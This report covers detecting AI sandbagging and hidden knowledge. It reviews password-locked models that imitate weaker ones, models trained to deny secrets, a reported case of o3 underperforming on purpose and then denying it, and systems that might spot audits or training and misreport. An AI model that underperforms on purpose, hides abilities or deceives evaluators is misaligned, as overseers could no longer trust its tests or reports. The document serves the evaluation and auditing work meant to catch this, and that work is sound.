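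These experiments don't show whether a clever prompt would have worked, because Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make the models resist one.

### A blinded test

Taylor and colleagues ran a harder test as a game between two teams, organised by the UK AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, and the other had to work out which were sandbagging.

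Two of the five models held back. Cedar, a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on many tasks unless the prompt contained a password. Oak did so only on computer-security exercises. The other three models were harmless. One used too many double negatives, another sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and the third was Llama-3.1-8B, padded to look like a larger model.

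Cedar's mistakes looked ordinary, even on a test it had not been trained on. In one question, it had to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones. With the password, Cedar correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar treated the trombones as one item and answered 8. The real Llama-3.1-8B made the same kind of mistake and answered 6.

In the first round, the testers had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internals, but they could not train them. They judged only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. (They probably overstated their confidence, because the rules required firm verdicts.)

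These errors came largely from prompting. The testers tried worked examples and sixteen other instructions, expecting a sandbagging model to improve more than a harmless one. But Cedar improved less than the padded Llama, and harmless models sometimes did better with instructions unrelated to the task. Batorski and colleagues' irrelevant instructions had a similar effect. A score that rises under a new prompt is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging.

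The testers varied the instructions but not the wording of the questions. Rewording the questions would have been very unlikely to unlock Cedar, because its password was a string of special tokens that doesn't occur in ordinary text. Oak's lock depended on how many spaces indented the description of its tools, so an agent that varied the layout might have unlocked it by accident.

Cedar's internals did show signs of deception. The testers had trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave Cedar high scores for deception on many tests. But double negatives also produced high scores in a harmless model, and the testers didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

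In the second round, the testers could also train the models. After fine-tuning on a single correct solution to a test question, Cedar scored higher than it did with its password. This revealed that Cedar had been holding back, although the testers still judged only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time before they could train Oak on a security exercise, but a later analysis found that one example would have raised its score there by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13, so much of the 35-point gain probably came from what Oak learned from the example.

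Training can also raise the score of a model that isn't sandbagging. One such model gained 10 points on GPQA's science questions, so it remained under suspicion. At noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after training on one example, because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy a winning game. One-example training was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The example also had to come from the task being tested, since examples from other tests barely raised Oak's score on security exercises.

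Questioning worked better in an easier trial round with different models. The sandbagging models in that round had learned from examples of a model following instructions to underperform, and one sometimes made obviously intentional errors. The testers caught that model by reading its answers, and they cleared all three harmless models. The two games involved only ten models and one team of testers, which is too few to estimate a detection rate reliably.

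### Secrets

A system can also conceal a fact. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One kind gave hints about a word without saying it. Another followed a coded instruction in the prompt without revealing its meaning, and the third tailored its answers to the user's gender.

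A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret, using one method at a time. Starting the secret-keeping model's reply for it gave success rates above 90% for the coded instruction and the user's gender, though a random guess at gender is right half the time and the guesser had five tries at the instruction. The method did much worse on the secret word, probably because training had strongly suppressed that word.

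Cywiński and colleagues also gave the guesser information from the models' activations. One method showed which words a model favoured partway through its processing, and another split the activations into features that people can interpret. Both usually helped, but less than starting the reply did. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may contain little trace of it. The activations were useful on ordinary questions that required the model to use the secret.

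Full access to the internals was therefore less useful here than a small addition to text access. The guesser saw only one exchange, and Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a longer conversation might have uncovered the secrets through text alone.

### Attention heads in sandbagging models

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of sandbagging in how a model's attention heads work together. Attention heads are the components that pass information between tokens.

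They gave four models 400 MMLU questions under two conditions, with an instruction to answer correctly and with an incentive to answer wrongly. For every pair of heads, they measured how closely the outputs varied together from question to question:

S = −½ Σ log(1 − ρᵣ²),

where each ρᵣ is a correlation between a pattern in one head's output and a matching pattern in the other's. S is zero if the outputs are uncorrelated and grows as the correlations approach 1. They linked the 25% of pairs with the highest S. Using the honest condition, they sorted the heads into groups that tend to vary together, and then counted each head's links within its group.

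Heads had fewer links within their groups when the models were sandbagging, in all 16 combinations of four models and four grouping methods. The average share of other heads that a head was linked to within its group fell by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points. Paraphrasing the honest instruction changed this share by at most 0.24 points. This control is useful but lenient, because an incentive to fail changes the prompt much more than a paraphrase does.

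Niyigaba and colleagues found stronger evidence by switching heads off. Disabling the heads that had lost the most links raised accuracy under sandbagging more than disabling the same number of random heads did on average. Accuracy under honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 points.

They then compared several ways of recovering the hidden performance. The last column below shows a method that trains only the selected heads. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added parameters.

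| Model, accuracy on MMLU | Sandbagging | Reply started | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning (LoRA) | Selected heads trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 30.8% | 15.6% | 64.9% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 67.8% | 73.0% | 57.1% | 70.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 42.3% | 51.3% | 60.1% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 27.8% | 20.0% | 74.5% | 76.8% |

For Qwen3-32B, five examples in the prompt were enough and did better than any training method. For Mistral-24B and Llama-3.3-70B, prompting recovered little or made things worse, and only training brought accuracy above 60%.

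Some of this sandbagging would have been easy to notice from outside. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%, but Llama-3.3-70B scored 16.5%. On ARC-Challenge, a science test for schoolchildren, it scored only 6.5%. A model that picks an option every time and scores this far below chance must have some information about which options are right, because it is avoiding them. Cedar would not be detectable this way, because it imitated a weaker model that was trying to answer correctly.

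Niyigaba and colleagues also tested four versions of Mistral that Hofstätter and colleagues had built for *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Two had a password lock. For these, prompting with five examples did about as well as the best training method, or better. It brought them to 57.8% and 51.4%, while training the selected heads brought them to 52.3% and 51.6%, and fine-tuning all their parameters brought them to only 28.2% and 17.8%. The other two had a different kind of lock, called circuit-breaking. Five examples brought these to only 26.8% and 28.1%. Starting the reply brought one of them to 60.8%, and training the selected heads worked best for the other, at 39.2%.

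The poor results of full fine-tuning are surprising, because Taylor and colleagues cite *The Elicitation Game* as evidence that a few examples can unlock such models. Greenblatt and colleagues' result on MMLU suggests that, if the answers were single letters, a handful of examples may have taught the models too little.

### When a prompt misses what the activations contain

Probing a model's activations can reveal more than prompting it does, even when nobody has trained the model to hide anything. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models can tell what a user's request requires, such as looking up information, doing a calculation or changing something in another system. Requests fall into eight classes, one for each combination of requirements. Probes on the activations of four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, identified the class correctly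 for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 requests. The same models named the correct class for only 54% to 69% when given a prompt with four examples.

The probes had a large advantage because they learned from 1,600 labelled requests. A simple classifier trained on the same requests, using only words and letter sequences, reached 86%, so much of the gap may come from the labels. Better evidence of an internal signal comes from 220 requests with misleading wording, on which the probes scored 58% to 62% and the best text-only classifier scored 39%.

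Choo and colleagues caution that other prompts or further training might let the models name the classes correctly. Their experiment shows that the models' answers to one fixed prompt left out information that was available in the activations.

### Would real concealment look like this?

The models in the sandbagging and secret-keeping experiments hid things because researchers had trained or instructed them to. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password lock may work like a simple switch, whereas naturally hidden abilities could depend on context in more complicated ways. Their models had also been specially trained on the hidden task, which may have made the ability easier to recover.

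Cywiński and colleagues had a related problem in an earlier draft. Methods that read the activations looked unrealistically effective on the model with the secret word, because its narrow training data had biased its activations towards the secret. The researchers corrected this by mixing ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested one part of this objection, that locks are easy to undo only because researchers add them late in training. They trained very small models from scratch with the lock in place. These models took two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the total was still small.

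Taylor and colleagues argue that Cedar may even be harder to catch than a natural case. It was trained to underperform in a fixed way, so it never had to work out when and how to do so. A system that works this out in its written reasoning could reveal that it is underperforming. Directly trained models are also a realistic stand-in for what a dishonest developer might produce.

Natural cases of systems holding back may already exist. Cywiński and colleagues cite Schoen and colleagues (2025), who reported that OpenAI's o3 strategically underperformed on a fictional test of dangerous abilities and then denied it.

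The finding that questioning can fail is more likely to hold for real systems than the finding that training works. Cedar shows that a capable model can pass for a weaker one under extensive questioning, even if natural sandbagging works differently. The success of one-example training is weaker evidence, because the locked models were not trained in two strategies that a system with goals of its own might use. Such a system might perform well whenever it recognised that it was in training and underperform elsewhere, or it might avoid giving good answers during reinforcement learning, leaving none to reward.

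### How much access an audit needs

An audit is a structured check of whether a system meets certain criteria. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024, before most of these experiments, that questioning alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. Finding no faults may mean only that the tester never tried the right input, as with a series of failed rewordings. A developer who knows the test can also correct the system's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

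Access to a model's internals could provide some of the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. Questioning the model can reveal this behavior. But if no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't do it. They acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

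Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more emphasis on the benefits of questioning a system. They argue that auditors should always have at least black-box access, and more where the purpose of the audit requires it. A model's answers can show how it behaves, which training data and design documents can't, because the same data and design can produce very different models. Auditors can also put the same questions to systems with different designs and repeat them easily, all without seeing trade secrets.

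One of their arguments fails if the system is sandbagging. They claim that human recruiters could manipulate an audit by misreporting whom they would hire, whereas an AI system's answers are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. But a system that recognises an audit can also misreport what it would do.

The rest of their case is stronger. When questioning does uncover an ability, the finding doesn't depend on any theory of the system's internals. Casper and colleagues themselves say that human-written prompts are among the most effective ways to find faults in language models. They add that faults found by studying the internals of openly available models often appear in closed ones too, so an outside tester can benefit from internal methods without access to the closed system.

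The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since according to both, some audits need more than questioning. How much more depends on what the auditor wants to establish. Fine-tuning on good examples has the best record so far for supporting a claim that a system lacks an ability, though it worked poorly on some of the locked Mistral models.

Developers have reason to resist deeper access, which could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run internal tests through an interface that keeps the parameters on the developer's servers, or work on site. They compare this to nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency sends its own experts into facilities. Charnock and colleagues propose matching access to the stakes. Text access might be enough for a minor update, while partial access to the internals would suit a significant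 jump in ability, and full access a model whose release depends on the result.

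## How to run and report such a test

Most outside testers have only text access, so if they suspect a model is holding back, they can't fine-tune it or read its activations. They can still measure what rewording brings out of a system, but they have to make the important choices before they see any results. Otherwise, a tester who is unhappy with the coverage figure can inflate it by sending a few more rewordings.

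The fullest official advice is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide to automatically graded tests in general. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), through which nine countries and the European Union cooperate on testing AI. The procedure below applies the guide's advice to rewording and adds the controls that rewording needs.

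### The procedure

1. Write down what the test is for and how many queries it will use. Ten rewordings per question is a reasonable start, but a test of possible misuse should allow roughly as many attempts as a real attacker would make. Committing to a plan before collecting data is called preregistration. NAAIMES considers it best practice, and Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a protocol for it.

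2. Search for good ways of rewording on one set of questions and compute the scores on another. NAAIMES calls mixing the two "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". It suggests two to five questions for trying things out by hand, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final scores. These percentages are only a rule of thumb. If a tester has 200 questions in total, they leave just 40 to 60 for scoring, which is too few for most comparisons.

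3. Fix the reformulator's instructions, generate the rewordings of the scored questions, and check them for changed meaning before sending any. After the replies are in, it is tempting to find fault only with the rewordings that failed. Replace the rejected ones until every question has the same number. Whoever writes the rewordings shouldn't have the answer key.

4. Send the original wording as many times as there are rewordings, each time in a new conversation. Mix the two kinds of query in random order and use the same settings and the same provider for both. Providers can serve the same model in versions that differ in ability, and a change halfway through the test could look like an effect of wording.

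5. Grade every reply by the same rule, without telling the grader which wording produced it. If a language model does the grading, have people check a sample. Rerun replies that a technical fault cut short, in both groups, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

6. Report the scores for both groups together with the number of attempts, the margins of error, and the instructions and settings that the tester tried and dropped.

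The repeats in step 4 are necessary even at a temperature of zero. NAAIMES warns that replies still vary at that setting, for example because of how a provider groups requests for processing. Some of the differences Faghih and colleagues found between paraphrases may therefore not have been caused by wording, even though they had switched off random sampling.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 300 open-ended questions. The tester uses 100 of them to compare five sets of instructions for the reformulator, with ten rewordings per question, which takes 5,000 queries. The other 200 questions are for scoring. Ten rewordings and ten plain repeats of each take 4,000 queries, so the whole project needs 9,000, and more than half of them go into the search. These are invented results for the 200 scored questions:

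| Score | What it counts | Ten repeats of the original | Ten rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Questions whose first reply is correct | 103 (51.5%) | 98 (49%) |
| Average | Correct replies out of 2,000 | 1,020 (51%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| Best case (coverage) | Questions with at least one correct reply | 120 (60%) | 144 (72%) |
| All correct | Questions with ten correct replies | 84 (42%) | 60 (30%) |

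Looking only at the averages would lead a tester to conclude that wording makes no difference. The repeats are needed to measure how much rewording adds. Asking the original question ten times accounts for 8.5 points of the 20.5-point rise from 51.5% to 72%, so the rewordings add 12 points. Without the repeats, a tester would credit rewording with the whole rise.

That 12-point gain has a margin of error. Say that 30 questions got a correct answer only from a rewording and 6 only from a repeat. The standard error of the difference, as a share of N questions, is

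√[30 + 6 − (30 − 6)²/N] / N,

which for N = 200 is 2.9 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 6 to 18 points. With 50 questions and the same proportions, it would run from about 1 to 23.

More attempts per question don't make up for too few questions. In this example, the single score has a margin of error of about 7 points, and averaging over ten repeats only reduces it to a little over 6, because most of the uncertainty comes from which questions were in the test. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), at the US standards agency NIST, propose statistical models that divide the variation in a score among its sources and estimate how difficult each question is. A tester with this much data could use such a model to separate the effects of question, wording and chance.

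The 30 questions that only a rewording solved are worth retesting, because some may have been solved by lucky guesses. Rewordings tend to produce more distinct answers than repeats do, which raises the chance baseline. The tester can send five new rewordings and five more repeats of each question, another 300 queries. The repeats are needed because these questions were picked out partly for failing ten times in the original wording. A question that the system gets right once in 15 tries will fail ten times in a row about half the time, so in the next round the original wording may do just as well as the rewordings.

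The fall in the all-correct score, from 42% to 30%, also needs checking. If 2% of the rewordings were faulty, about 18% of the sets of ten would contain at least one, which could account for around 15 of the 24 questions lost. A second reader could check the failed rewordings of questions that the system always got right in the original wording. These should be mixed with successful rewordings so that the reader can't tell which failed.

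### Why risk and reliability need different scores

If a system gives a useful answer to a dangerous question 1% of the time, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one. Likewise, if a system gives a wrong answer to a routine question 1% of the time, a job that depends on 100 such answers has a 63% chance of including at least one wrong answer. Both risks are hard to see from the average score, which is 1% in the first case and 99% in the second.

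Two systems can also have the same average accuracy but behave differently. For example, system A might always answer the same 90% of the questions correctly and always get the rest wrong, while system B has an independent 90% chance of being right each time it answers any question.

| | Average | Best of ten | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| System B | 90% | Almost 100% | 35% |

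If the questions concern weapons, B is the more dangerous system, since anyone willing to ask twice will probably get a correct answer to any of them. If they concern drug doses, B is less dependable for someone who asks once and trusts the reply, because it can get any question wrong. B is also easier to fix, since a majority vote over ten of its answers would be right more than 99% of the time, whereas voting can't help A.

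NAAIMES recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and "worst-case statistics" for risk. The term "worst-case" can mislead, because when the ability being tested is dangerous, the system's highest score is the worst case for the public.

In the worked example, suppose the 200 questions test knowledge that would help someone carry out an attack, and the tester has agreed in advance that coverage above 65% after ten attempts calls for stronger safeguards. Asking each question once gives 51.5%, repeating it gives 60%, and rewording it gives 72%. Only the rewording result exceeds the threshold, and the lower end of its margin of error is still just above 65%.

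The 72% figure applies only to an attacker who can recognise a correct answer. Someone who can run a piece of code to see whether it works has a nearly perfect selector, but someone who has to choose among ten chemical procedures by how convincing they look does not. For the second person, a better estimate might be the accuracy of a majority vote over the rewordings, say 52%. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* makes the related point that malicious actors differ in their expertise at writing prompts and assessing outputs. A report on risk should therefore give both the selected accuracy and the coverage, and describe the kind of attacker to whom each applies.

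When the test measures reliability, the rewordings stand in for the many ways real users might ask. The average of 50% is the chance that a user with a randomly chosen question and wording gets a correct answer. The all-correct score of 30% is the share of questions answered correctly under all ten wordings. Even these 60 questions aren't guaranteed to be safe, because ten correct replies in a row can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate as high as 26% on any one of them, by the same reasoning as for a run of failures.

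Both extreme scores also depend on the number of attempts, so an all-correct score from ten attempts isn't comparable with one from three. If c of n replies to a question are correct, the chance that k replies drawn at random from the n are all correct is

C(c, k) / C(n, k).

This is the counterpart of the formula for coverage. A question with nine correct replies out of ten scores 0 on the all-correct measure for ten attempts, but 84/120, or 0.70, for three. Publishing c for every question lets readers calculate coverage or the all-correct score for any smaller number of attempts.

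### What official guidance asks of testers

In the European Union, the main document is the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. It applies to the most capable models, which the EU's AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026.

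Companies that sign the Code commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art. It must minimise the risk that testers fail to bring out an ability and the risk that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging. The methods listed include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, extra computation and access to tools. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation that relevant misusers could do, and the test conditions must match the model's expected use.

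The Code's strongest argument for testing many wordings is its commitment to match misusers. An attacker who fails with one wording can easily try another, so asking only once doesn't match even an unskilled attacker. The Code also lists rerunning a test under different conditions, including with prompts of different strength, as one way to show that the results are sound. But its appendix on model evaluations doesn't specify how many attempts to make or which score to report, so companies could meet the commitment with very different tests.

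It is more specific about resources. Evaluation teams should have enough computing power for reruns and enough time for the test, which it puts at 20 business days or more in most cases. They should also have appropriate access to the model, which may include access to its activations, gradients and written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or a search finds nobody qualified.

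NAAIMES also leaves the number of trials to the tester, who should balance it against the budget and record the choice. It says that the best of several attempts, a majority vote and an average measure different things, so the tester has to choose the one that fits the purpose. It also says that grading should be the same for every model, but prompting need not be. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and a poor score then shows little about what the second model can do.

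A test that compares two models' reliability should use the same rewordings for both, but one that compares their best performance should search for the best rewordings separately for each model, using the same number of queries.

The AI Security Institute's elicitation techniques include generating several candidate responses and choosing the best one. Its protocol calls for a suitable baseline, a pilot study and precautions against leaking test data into the search. Its researchers also share negative results with one another to avoid repeating failed attempts. Outside readers would benefit from seeing negative results too. If a tester tried 30 rewordings and published only the best, readers would need to know about the other 29 to judge how much of the gain came from selection.

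NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide until 31 March 2026, says consistent practices in this area are only beginning to emerge. Princeton University researchers responded with *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which highlights their findings on how reliably AI agents perform.

### The access some evaluators received in late 2026

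A few organisations now work with much more than text access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

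METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning themselves.

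METR had reported far fewer problems of this kind earlier in the year, in an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* contained no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those it noted. The comparison suggests that closer access can leave evaluators with more evidence that they aren't free to publish. It doesn't show that Anthropic became more secretive, because the two assessments covered different subjects.

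OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their work is narrower in scope:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or the controls on them. As Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains, this includes whether tests can bring out such behaviour at all.
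- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests and how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication. Apollo Research considers it essential to be able to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, and it secured the right to do so.

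OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge.

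### Testing through the public interface

Everyone else has to test the finished product after its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even tests of the final version shortly before release come too late for some risks. A model may do harm while the company is using it internally, and the danger may depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model. The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Trying more rewordings of a question doesn't solve the first two problems and doesn't reliably solve the third.

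The public interface is often the best place to test reliability, though. Users get the model with its safeguards, hidden instructions and default settings, all of which affect whether they receive a correct answer. An evaluator inside the company who tests a version without safeguards would have to repeat the test on the public version to learn how reliable the product is.

A test of dangerous abilities through the same interface shows what a member of the public can get if the tester tries as hard as an attacker would. It shows less about the underlying model, because safeguards can hide its abilities. Refusals therefore belong in a separate column next to the four scores.

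Outside testers also reveal their questions to the company when they send them. Companies that have signed the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* have agreed not to undermine external evaluations by storing or analysing the test queries without permission, but this probably doesn't protect someone with an ordinary account. Sending each of 200 questions 20 times makes the set easy to spot. If the questions later end up in training data, the next model's scores will be too high. The tester can guard against this by withholding a second set of similar questions from the current model and using it to check any large improvement in the next one.

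The company may also change the model behind the interface without notice, so the report should give the test dates along with the model's name. In the worked example, an outside tester could write that, for 72% of the questions, the public version correctly answered at least one of ten rewordings on those dates with its safeguards on. This result would not establish that the model is unable to answer the other 28%.
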